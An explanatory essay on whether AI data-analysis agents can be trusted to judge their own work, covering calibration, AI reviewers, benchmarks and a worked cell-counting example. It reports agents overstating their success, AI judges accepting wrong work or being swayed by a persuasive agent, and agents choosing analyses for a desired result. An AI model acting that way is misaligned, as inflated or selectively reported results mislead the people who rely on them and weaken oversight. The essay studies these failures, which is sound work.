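# How far AI agents can be trusted to evaluate their own data analyses

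## How an AI agent analyses data and judges the result

An AI agent for data analysis is a large language model, a program that generates text and code, connected to tools that let it open files, run its code and read the output. A person gives it data and a question in ordinary language, and the agent works out how to answer, does the computing and writes up the result. Such a system is an *analysis agent* because it chooses each step based on earlier results. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same distinction and excludes systems that only turn one request into one query.

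Agents differ in how much of this work a person sees. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) sorts systems from L0 to L5 according to who directs the work, who supervises it and who answers for it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes the more autonomous agents as building their own queries and combining results across steps without a human inspecting each action. The user then reads a conclusion, often with the agent's own opinion that the work is sound. In *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, Zhu (2026) reviewed 60 analysis systems and found only seven with documented ways for people to examine assumptions, the choice of method or the risk of a misleading analysis.

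### One analysis, step by step

Suppose a biologist has 60 microscope images of cells, 30 from dishes treated with a drug and 30 from untreated dishes, and wants to know whether the drug reduces the number of cells. She also has 12 practice images in which an expert has outlined every cell by hand. She gives all of it to an agent. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The agent first reads the question and opens a few of the data files. It sees bright cells on a dark background and works out from the folder names which images belong to the treated dishes. To count the cells, it needs to segment the images, which means deciding which pixels belong to which cell. It proposes three candidate methods, a simple brightness threshold and two neural networks that other researchers have trained on cell images.

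The agent runs all three methods on the practice images and reads a score for each. A common score is Dice, which is twice the number of pixels that the method and the expert both mark as cell, divided by the number the method marks plus the number the expert marks. A perfect match gives 1. The networks score 0.86 and 0.88, and the threshold scores 0.81. The agent then changes settings (minimum cell size, amount of smoothing) and tries again. After twenty runs, the threshold with heavy smoothing reaches 0.91, so the agent keeps that method. It looks at a few outlines, judges them accurate, and applies the method to the 60 real images. It finds an average of 80 cells per untreated image and 65 per treated image, and writes that the drug reduces cell number by 19%.

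That answer is wrong, because heavy smoothing merges touching cells. Suppose two touching cells cover 500 pixels each. If the method marks them as a single blob of 1,020 pixels, Dice is still 0.99, but the count is one instead of two. The untreated images lose the most cells this way because they are the most crowded. The true averages are 100 and 70, a fall of 30%. No error message appeared, and the agent picked the method with the best score.

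Real systems run much the same loop. *GenCellAgent* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that chooses a segmentation tool, runs it and checks the quality of the output. For structures that no existing tool covers, a language model that can read images scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and suggests changes. After five rounds, the system keeps the attempt with the highest score. These scores are the model's own assessment and don't use expert outlines. When Yu and colleagues checked them against expert outlines, the highest-scoring attempt was the best of the five in 38.8% of cases for mitochondria and 22.9% for the Golgi apparatus (both are structures inside cells). Random choice would find the best attempt 20% of the time. The chosen attempt was often nearly as good as the best one, and the Golgi figure is based on only 35 images.

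### Four things an agent can judge

"The analysis is correct" can mean at least four things, and they differ a lot in how easily anyone can check them.

The weakest claim an agent can make about its analysis is that the code ran, for example that it took in 60 images and produced 60 counts. The computer reports most failures of this kind automatically.

The next question is whether the code computed what it was supposed to. If the agent had swapped the treated and untreated labels when joining two tables, the code would still have run, but the drug would have appeared to increase the number of cells. Recalculating the result or testing the code on data with a known answer can expose this kind of mistake.

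The agent also has to judge whether the method suits the question. The smoothed threshold was a good way to measure how much of an image cells cover, but the biologist had asked how many cells there were. Nothing in the code or the arithmetic would reveal this mismatch.

Last, the conclusion has to follow from the result. Even if the 30% fall is correct, it would not establish that the drug kills cells, since the drug might instead slow their division or loosen them so that they wash off the dish. And if all 30 treated images came from three dishes, the biologist has closer to three independent observations than thirty. Zhu cites a real case of this kind from an agent called CellVoyager, where an expert asked for a comparison between donors instead of individual cells.

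Zhu sorts errors along similar lines. Explicit checks can catch failed tool calls and some numerical errors, but an unsupported generalisation or a misleading explanation can remain even when the code runs correctly. Sometimes the data lack the information needed for a check. In one of Zhu's examples, a person asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more, and the pattern depends on a few days with very low step counts. Those may have been quiet days, or days when the person took the watch off at work. Only the person knows which, so the agent can't find out by rereading the data.

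### Three possible judges

The agent can judge its own work within the same run. It can then see the whole history, including the nineteen settings it rejected. It can also see its earlier arguments for its choice, which may sway its judgment.

A fresh instance of the same model starts without that history. It is given only what someone chooses to include, perhaps the final code and the report, so it isn't tied to the first agent's reasoning. But the two share their training and may well misread the same image in the same way. The fresh instance also has no record of the nineteen rejected settings unless someone includes them. In most of the experiments in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a software fix, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. Judgement by the same agent and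 by a fresh instance of its model both count as *self-evaluation*.

The remaining option is to have a different model judge the result. Its mistakes may overlap less with those of the first model, though how much less depends on the pair. GenCellAgent uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to plan and execute and Gemini 3.0 Flash to evaluate, which are successive generations of one family. An *AI judge* is any language model that grades an agent's work, even if the agent runs on the same model. AI judges can show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate their own output above equally good output from others.

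### What a stated confidence is worth

Judges often give their verdict as a probability. Suppose the biologist gives the agent ten sets of images, and the agent says each of its answers is 70% likely to be right. An expert later finds that seven are right and three are wrong.

This agent has perfect *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success, because 70% of the answers it rated at 70% were right. Its *overconfidence*, the mean predicted success minus the actual success rate, is zero. But its confidence doesn't help find the three wrong answers, because the agent lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to correct work than to incorrect work.

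The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs, all of them ties here, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Compare a second agent with the same seven successes:

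| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Overconfidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Second agent | 99% | 90% | 26.3 points | 1.0 |

If the biologist has time to recheck three answers, she should prefer the second agent, even though it is badly overconfident. She will find every error by rechecking the three answers with the lowest confidence. With the first agent, she can only choose at random and will find an average of 0.9 of the three errors.

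Overconfidence is also easier to correct, provided there are tasks with known outcomes from which to learn the correction. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's stated probabilities afterwards and reduced the average gap between confidence and success to about one percentage point. Such rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve an AUROC of 0.58. An agent can have both faults. In the same experiments, Gemini 3 Pro gave its fixes an average 77% chance of working, but 22% worked, and its AUROC was 0.51. The experiments used programming tasks, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

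### What to check the work against

*Held-out data* are data that the agent is not given while it chooses and tunes its method. In the example, the agent tuned on all 12 practice images and then relied on its score for the same 12. The best of twenty scores tends to overstate how well the method works (a *selection effect*), so the biologist would have done better to set aside four of the images for a final test. Yu and colleagues separated their data in this way when they tested how GenCellAgent chooses among tools. The agent compared each new image with 62 reference images, none of which were among the 4,718 test images. Held-out data would not have exposed the fused cells, because Dice would have been high on the four held-out images too, for the same reason.

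A *reference solution* is an expert answer or worked analysis that someone can compare with the agent's work. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test microscopy agents on tasks from 16 published studies. Agents receive the raw images and a biologist's request, but not the published result. An outcome score from 0 to 1 measures how close each agent's output files come to that result. Agents did well on routine two-dimensional tasks, but on some tasks that added depth or time, no agent scored above 0.19.

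Matching a reference has known weaknesses. An agent can reach the right answer by luck or from memory of the publication, and a valid alternative analysis can lose marks for differing from the expert's. Pan and colleagues argue that the second problem matters less in imaging, because an outline of a cell describes the specimen whichever program drew it. The larger difficulty is that the biologist needs the agent precisely because she has no reference solution for her 60 images.

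An analysis can easily differ from the expert's because it involves so many choices. A *specification* is one complete set of these choices, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and test. With three segmentation methods, two rules for discarding blurred images, two outcomes (cell count or area covered) and two statistical tests, the biologist's question already has 24 specifications. Zhou and colleagues note that data tasks rarely have a single canonical solution.

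### Where current systems put their checks

Zhou and colleagues divide the work of these agents into five stages: perception (working out what the data contain), planning, execution, verification and repair. An agent can revisit these stages in any order. In this scheme, self-checking belongs to verification. Some systems score intermediate steps, using either a specially trained model or a group of agents that criticise one another. Others test results against explicit rules, or trace a failure back to the step that caused it.

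But agents also judge their own work in the other stages. During perception, some attach a confidence score to their reading of a table. During planning, one database agent writes several candidate queries and takes a majority vote on their results. During repair, an agent reruns the analysis to see whether a fix worked. How useful each check is depends on where its information comes from. Queries written by one model can agree because they share a misreading, and a rule catches only the kinds of mistake its author anticipated.

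According to Zhou and colleagues, current systems also don't pass uncertainty from one stage to the next. An agent may be only fairly sure what a column means, but it then treats that guess as fact in later steps. Because the guess produces valid code, the agent can finish without an explicit error even though its output is wrong or incomplete. Zhou and colleagues call this a *silent failure*.

A check can also be thorough without testing whether the result is correct. *Agentic-J* (Johanns, Moor and colleagues, 2026) presents a microscopy system in which a separate agent, which cannot change anything, audits every finished project against community checklists. The checklists cover items such as software versions, key settings and scale bars. These are useful, but a project could pass them all with a wrong cell count. In one trial, the system had to decide which parasites were in dying host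 cells. It reached 88.89% accuracy but missed half of the positive cases. Those figures imply that about 22% of cases were positive, so answering "not dying" every time would have scored about 78%. The workflow documented the shortfall by itself and suggested plausible causes, but Johanns and colleagues still considered refinement by an expert critical for trustworthy output.

A correct final answer can come from a wrong analysis. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that gives a plausible answer while relying on the wrong part of an image, and they warn that repeated successes do not show that a strategy is reliable. In the cell example, suppose the method misses ten cells per image by merging neighbours and counts ten specks of dust as cells. The errors cancel, so its total of 100 matches the expert's count. On cleaner slides with no dust to count, the same method would report 90.

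Pan and colleagues graded agents' steps as well as their answers. A vision-language model scored each agent's choice of method and quality control against a checklist written by experts, but this score did not distinguish correct runs from wrong ones.

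## Three views on how far to trust an agent's verdict

Researchers hold three main views on how far to trust an agent's verdict, though few hold any of them in a pure form. Suppose an agent tells the biologist that the drug reduces cell number by 19% and that the work passed review. Some researchers would let her rely on the result if a separate AI reviewer had rerun the code and found no problems. Others would want to compare the counts with something independent of the agent, such as an expert's counts for a few of the images. A third group would also ask what other analyses the agent ran, since it may have reported only the one with the best result.

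### Automated checking is good enough for much of the work

Agents can produce more analyses than people have time to read. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It tries many versions of each experiment, and at the end of each stage a language model picks the most promising one to develop further. A person could hardly make all of those choices. Yamada and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer because they wanted to compare papers written with many different models. Its accept-or-reject decisions matched those of conference reviewers about as well as human reviewers match one another.

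A reviewer can predict whether a conference will accept a paper without noticing that the cell counts are wrong. So although it seems unfair to reject an AI reviewer for disagreeing with competent reviewers about as often as they disagree with each other, that comparison covers only acceptance decisions.

A second argument is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that the same is true of reasoning in general, because a solver has to discover a whole chain of deductions from the problem to the answer, while a checker only has to decide whether each step follows.

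Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult problems and then judged each step of their own work, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models recognised at least some of their errors.

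It's less clear that the advantage carries over to data analysis. Everything needed to check a proof is on the page, but someone checking the cell counts has to know that the cells touch and that the biologist wanted a count. Models also aren't always better at checking than at generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that self-correction methods assume they are, and cites earlier work in which models seemed better at generating.

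Supporters also expect models to improve. Yamada and colleagues found that the quality of The AI Scientist's papers rose with the release date of the underlying model, and they argue that people should judge such a system partly by how it is likely to improve. They concede that confident errors could persist and keep people from reliably trusting its output. The Automated Reviewer supplied the quality scores, however, so anyone who doubts AI reviewers has reason to doubt the trend too.

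*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) has a similar difficulty. Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament, giving each an Elo rating, as used in chess. The ratings rose as the system used more computing time. The paper reports that the ratings agreed with the system's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers. This gives some reason to trust the ratings, but they aren't calculated from known answers, and a new hypothesis has no known answer to check them against.

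In newer systems, the reviewer does more than read the paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a separate agent running Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the study, checks that the plans came before the results, searches for earlier work and writes a verdict with numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to respond and submit its final version. No person gives research advice at any point. *Agon* (2026), which describes another system, objects that AI reviewers elsewhere can criticise a finished paper but can't block its release. It argues that iteration without such a gate can turn into drift.

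### A verdict needs evidence from outside the agent

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) accept that checking can be easy, but they ask what does the checking. One success they discuss is FunSearch, which has produced new mathematics. A language model proposes programs, and a separate evaluator runs them to see which ones work. In formal theorem proving, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step against the rules of logic) accepts or rejects each proof. Ding and colleagues conclude that discovery is trustworthy when "a verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts".

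Agents that turn data into reports rarely have such a verifier and, according to Ding and colleagues, mostly grade themselves. Of the 24 research systems they examined, nine ran in a closed loop, meaning the system acts on its own results. Seven of the nine only did mechanical reruns, and an eighth claimed validation without any external check. The only one with external validation inside the loop predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues treat some of these figures as rough, because a second person coding the same papers agreed less often on questions such as autonomy. A rerun can't show whether the method was right, since the biologist would get 80 and 65 cells again if she reran the smoothed threshold.

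Agreement among several AI judges has the same weakness unless they have something to compare the work with. The judges in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) have the reference answer or a full solution, while the models they grade have neither. Each judge is therefore already fairly reliable, and combining several improves reliability further. Without the answer, judges can persuade each other to accept a mistake. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on the use of agents in the Earth sciences, cites an experiment in which one persuasive agent substantially lowered a group's accuracy while increasing its agreement on wrong answers. The paper recommends external tools, re-execution and checks that "fail closed", meaning that the run stops unless the check passes.

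Physicists have long thought about this problem, because they never observe a Higgs boson directly and have to infer it from statistical patterns in the data. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, give the example of a model that generates simulated detector signals. Each signal may look realistic even though the model gets the overall distribution wrong, so inspecting individual signals won't expose the fault. An analysis that relies on the model could then report a particle that isn't there. Physicists can test the whole analysis on simulated data with a known answer, but Grosso and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulation would bias the result.

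Two benchmarks from 2026 start from this need for outside evidence but differ on how much expert time it takes. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked coding agents to convert published recordings of mouse brain activity into a common format, a task in which one subtle error can ruin the dataset. In one run, an agent divided the recordings into time steps so coarse that they hid much of the variation in neural activity, yet a program that predicted behaviour from the data scored higher with the agent's version than with the expert's. AI judges were only slightly better than chance at spotting errors on their own, but clearly better when given expert solutions. Zhang and Branson recommend keeping a person involved and focusing manual review on the steps where agents tend to go wrong.

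Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, reply in effect that nobody can read everything. They write that expert review "does not scale", and that an AI judge can be tricked into accepting an analysis that an expert would reject. Their alternative is to run the agent's finished code on simulated datasets whose true values the agent has never seen. Experts decide once per task what to vary and what a correct analysis must deliver, and then apply the same test to every agent. (Heinrich is an author of both physics papers, so they aren't fully independent voices.)

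I think these views differ mostly because they come from different fields. Grosso and colleagues say that the central role of simulation sets fundamental physics apart from most other uses of machine learning. A neuroscientist converting an unfamiliar dataset usually has no simulated copy with a known answer, so a person has to check the conversion. Zhang and Branson also reuse expert work where they can. Once they had written solutions for eight datasets, AI judges used those solutions to score newer agents. Novák and colleagues say a high score complements the review of an analysis, so experts can still examine the result on real data.

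Companies face a version of the same choice in A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a product and compare the outcomes. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) attributes trust in an agent to validated tools, expert-vetted knowledge and an enforced reporting standard, rather than to the model's capability alone. It also warns that an agent's helpfulness can lead to p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result) unless people set the launch criteria in advance.

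### The finished report hides the alternatives

P-hacking can mislead a reader even if every step in the report is sound. The biologist's question had 24 specifications. Suppose 20 of them show no clear effect, four show a clear fall in cell number, and the agent reports one of the four. An expert could find every choice in the report reasonable, but the report would omit the most important fact, which is that 20 other reasonable analyses found no clear effect.

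*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) argues that choosing an analysis for its result is often a bigger problem than flawed analysis. Reviewers ordinarily check whether an analysis is valid given the choices behind it, but they often can't tell whether the analyst settled on those choices because they gave a welcome answer. In the paper's experiment, agents assigned opposing beliefs drew opposing conclusions from the same data, and most of the reports passed both AI and human review.

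Scientists knew about this problem long before they had agents, but searching through specifications used to take time and skill. In the experiment, an agent could try 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68. Agents can also log every attempt, which human analysts rarely do, so Miao and colleagues think agents make such searches easier to audit as well as easier to run. They propose using those logs to estimate an *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

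Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had already asked journals and conferences to require the logs and code behind AI-generated papers. They studied two research systems, one of them a version of The AI Scientist, and used a language model to look for flaws such as choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores. The model's accuracy was 51% with only the final paper and 74% with the logs and code, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong even with the extra material. That material is also often missing. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

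However, the biologist can't tell from a log of alternatives which analysis is right. If most methods merge touching cells, the one method that separates them will give an unusual but correct answer. An m-value can show that a result is extreme among the analyses considered, but someone still has to work out why. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the value also depends on the agents and prompts that generate the comparison set, although two different agent systems gave very similar values in their tests.

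### Where the views are compatible

These researchers are often judging different claims. An automated check can often determine whether the code ran, but researchers need hand-counted images to determine whether the count is right, and a log to determine whether the conclusion depends on one convenient choice.

The methods overlap too. Miao and colleagues themselves used GPT-5.4 to screen analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated m-values only from analyses that passed. Their remedy for hidden search therefore depends on automated review removing bad analyses reasonably well. On the other side, Yamada and colleagues called blind review by people perhaps the fairest test of their system and submitted three of its papers to a workshop. *AutoResearch* (2026), which presents an autonomous research system, compared that system with others by auditing the files each one produced, rather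 than relying only on what the systems reported about themselves.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, suggests that human reviewers look only at the numbers an automated check can't trace to the recorded results. These numbers don't count as failures, because most of them in the study turned out to be traceable. This saves a good deal of reading, though the agent's wrong average of 65 cells would pass the automated check.

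The three views conflict over what to do when an AI reviewer has approved the work and nobody has checked further. The builders of autonomous systems let the work go ahead. Zhang and Branson say agents aren't yet reliable enough to be the main form of quality control, and Miao and colleagues would want to see the alternatives even after an expert had approved the report.

### The questions that divide them

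Four questions bear on who is right, and all of them are open to testing.

- Can agents recognise failure? The case for automated checking is much stronger if they can. The mathematical results are encouraging, but Ding and colleagues cite an older chemistry system, ChemCrow, whose builders found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones.
- Does a second judge help? It has to catch errors that the first one misses, and repeating the first judge's verdict won't show whether it does. In *Beyond fabrication*, a single judge gave stable verdicts when asked again, but a second judge passed twice as many papers.
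- How much does search distort the result? If trying many analyses barely moves the reported answer, a careful review of the final report may be enough. If it can reverse the answer, reviewers need the log.
- Are human reviewers a better standard? Anyone who wants outside evidence often ends up relying on experts, who also make mistakes and disagree. Human reviewers in *MLReplicate* (2026), a test of research agents, were markedly more critical of the agents' papers than the automated reviewers were, but a harsher reviewer isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

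## Whether agents recognise errors in their own work

One way to test self-evaluation is to ask agents how likely their work is to succeed and then check the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues did this with 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks, and a fix counted as successful if it passed a set of tests.

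A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at three stages. Before the work began, it could read the problem description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far at the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it saw the finished fix. At each stage it could read and search the files but couldn't run the tests.

A low estimate before the work would be a reason for the biologist to count the cells some other way, and a falling estimate during the work would be a reason to stop the run. An estimate afterwards would help her decide which results to recheck.

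### Confidence after the work

All three models greatly overestimated how often finished fixes succeeded, predicting rates of 73%, 77% and 61% against true rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. The table also gives results from before the work began and from a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, included where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
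| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

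GPT's AUROC after the work was 0.58, only a little better than chance, though the interval runs from slightly worse than chance to 0.70, which would be of some practical use. Gemini produced only 22 working fixes and Claude 27, too few for the experiment to measure discrimination precisely. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, because gaps of 34 to 55 points are too large for a small sample to explain.

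*Self-preference* doesn't explain the overconfidence, since the agents also overrated fixes written by a different model.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence with three other ways of asking agents how sure they were. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The paper gives a more favourable assessment of discrimination, concluding that the scores are useful for ranking work but should not be read as probabilities without correction.

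### Confidence before and during the work

For all three models, the agent that hadn't seen a fix ranked the tasks slightly better than the agent that had. The differences in AUROC were between 0.02 and 0.09, and none was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it's strange, because the later agent could read everything the earlier agent could, plus the fix.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the later agent *anchors* on the fix, judging it by how plausible it looks and not thinking enough about how hard the problem is. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the setting's exact internal name right without an outside reference. After the work, the agent saw code that looked sensible and raised the estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. Code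 that fills in a name can look finished whether or not the name is correct, so reading it did little to show whether the agent had the right one.

This is only one example. On average, seeing the fix barely changed the confidence of GPT (70% to 73%) or Claude (64% to 61%), and it lowered Gemini's from 99% to 77%. So anchoring can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, which was there before any fix existed. It could still explain why the agents ranked finished fixes so poorly, if attractive code raised their confidence in some hard tasks and untidy code lowered it in some easy ones.

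The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as the runs went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about as much on runs that went on to succeed as on runs that failed, so the decline doesn't show that the agents were noticing their mistakes. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points against 38. Stopping runs when these estimates were low would have discarded many that were going to succeed.

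Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and third, so its later doubts may have been somewhat informative.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a more hopeful result when it compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points on runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 points on runs that ended incorrectly, and the two groups diverged in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes this to early confidence reflecting whichever approach the agent is trying at the time, which it may soon abandon.

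The two findings are compatible. Kaddour and colleagues took their last mid-run estimate 75% of the way through the run, perhaps before the agent had settled on an answer, and their later reviewer saw the fix but not the run that produced it. An agent with a record of three failed attempts has a reason for doubt that a fresh instance lacks. However, the biologist can't tell from an average difference between two groups how often she would be misled about a single result.

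### Asking the agent to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for reviewing a finished fix. They told the agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability that the fix was correct, instead of just asking whether it was correct. In one task, an unsuccessful fix for the book catalogue OpenLibrary added a field to the list of data that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this small, plausible change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the output.

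Across all 100 tasks, the new prompt lowered average confidence by 12 to 15 points, which improves calibration. The agent may have found real flaws in the failed fixes and lowered its confidence in those. Or the prompt may have made it less confident in every fix, which would bring an overconfident agent's average confidence closer to its actual success rate without helping anyone identify the failures.

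The new prompt lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on working fixes and 12 points on failed ones, and AUROC didn't improve. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's scores gave much better calibration than the new prompt did, but because those scores had an AUROC near 0.5, rescaling would give nearly every fix a probability close to 35%.

Claude and Gemini seem to have found some real problems. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failed fixes and 8 on working ones, while Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. That is still cheap compared with an hour of a biologist's time, so I think the prompt is worth using, as long as nobody treats a lower score as proof that the agent looked in the right place.

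These three models are no longer current, but newer ones also have trouble reviewing code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, measured how often ten models accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work. This was hardly better than chance, because a reviewer that rejected 58% of all work at random would have accepted 42% of the wrong work. Opus 5.5 did somewhat better, since a reviewer that rejected 8% at random would have accepted 92% of the wrong work.

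### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Data analysis poses a difficulty that these coding tasks don't, because no test suite can determine whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could judge this, using 36 claims based on three published studies of Alzheimer's disease. They gave agents raw tables from a long-running patient study with 5,029 participants, and the agents had to choose which participants, measurements and methods to use.

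For each claim, an agent answered "supported", "contradicted" or "undetermined", and gave the number that decided its answer and the code that produced that number. The agents gave no percentage confidence, but they could answer "undetermined" if their own analysis hadn't settled the question. Experts wrote the reference answers after reviewing an analysis of each claim and seeing how the result changed with other reasonable choices.

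Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed three runs per study, giving 18 runs in total and 108 judgements per model. In every run, the agent's code reproduced its reported numbers and avoided the data-processing errors that the researchers had listed in advance. Yet each model matched the experts' conclusion in only 79 of its 108 judgements (73%).

Neither model called a claim supported when the experts called it contradicted, or the reverse. All the disagreements were about whether the evidence justified a definite answer. Claude was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. The models differ in the same direction as the strict and lenient reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, but the two tests are quite different and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

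The score of 73% also overstates how much the analyses contributed. When the models answered without any data, Claude matched the experts 59% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41%. They may have known the published findings or guessed from the wording of the claims. The data therefore added 14 percentage points for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra.

On the claims about tau, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, Claude's score fell from 75% without the data to 67% with it, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 33% to 86%. On the claims about cognitive decline, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% with and without the data, because the data improved its answers on four claims and worsened them on four others.

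The experts relied partly on judgement to separate "supported" claims from "undetermined" ones, and another panel might have drawn the line elsewhere. The test also covers only two models, one group of patients and 36 distinct claims, each repeated three times. But the contrast between perfect reproduction and 73% agreement would hold even if the exact figure were somewhat different.

The same benchmark shows that agents have become good at the computing itself. Zhong and colleagues tested 19 models on 56 brain-image processing tasks, first with step-by-step instructions and then with only the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with instructions and 0.949 without them. The best score among open-weight models fell from 0.845 with instructions to 0.658 without them.

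Twelve of the 56 tasks contained a faulty input, such as a corrupted image. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 55 tasks when it had instructions, so it handled at least 11 of the 12 correctly. Agents can therefore catch some serious problems by themselves. However, the tasks told them to report any unusable input, and a corrupted image is easier to recognise than evidence that is slightly too weak.

### Why many analyses can share one mistake

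One claim in NIBench was that people whose tau increases faster also decline faster. Claude found a positive association in 524 participants. It then ran a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the same size from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which people were in the study. Claude's interval ran from −0.009 to +0.367, which includes zero, so the data were compatible with no association.

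Claude nevertheless rated the claim as supported. It noted that 94% of its alternative analyses were statistically significant and none was negative, and argued that the interval reached zero only because a few participants had noisy measurements. The experts rated the claim as undetermined because it held up in only 68% of 2,000 random redraws of the participants. GPT-6 Astra, whose interval also included zero, agreed with the experts in all three runs.

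The 94% is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because all of those analyses used largely the same people. If the study happened to recruit a few people whose tau and symptoms both worsened quickly, they would push up the association in nearly every variant. Changing the model or the control variables tests whether the result depends on those choices, but it can't show whether different participants would have produced the same result.

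The same would happen if the biologist counted the cells in her 60 images with 32 different methods. If the treated dishes had started with fewer cells by chance, all 32 methods would probably find fewer cells. She would have good evidence that those images contain fewer cells, but she would need new dishes to find out whether the drug was responsible.

Extra analyses can add little when their errors are highly correlated. If *K* analyses are equally precise and the errors of every pair have correlation *ρ*, their average is, by a standard formula, as precise as that of *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent analyses. With 32 analyses and a correlation of 0.9 (numbers chosen for illustration), this is about 1.1 independent analyses, so 32 significant results would be scarcely stronger evidence than one.

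GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake on the claim that healthy people with signs of both amyloid (another protein linked to Alzheimer's) and tau develop dementia sooner than people with neither. In the experts' analysis, six of 36 people with both signs developed dementia, compared with two of 342 with neither. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases.

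The agent correctly noticed a weakness in the data, but it didn't affect the claim. Eight cases are too few to estimate precisely how much faster the first group progresses, but the claim was only about which group progresses faster. In one run, GPT-6 Astra estimated that the first group's rate was 45 times higher, with an interval from 9 to 230, so even the lowest value in the interval has the first group progressing faster. If the two groups had the same risk and the same length of follow-up, at least six of the eight cases would fall among those 36 people by chance only about once in 80,000 times.

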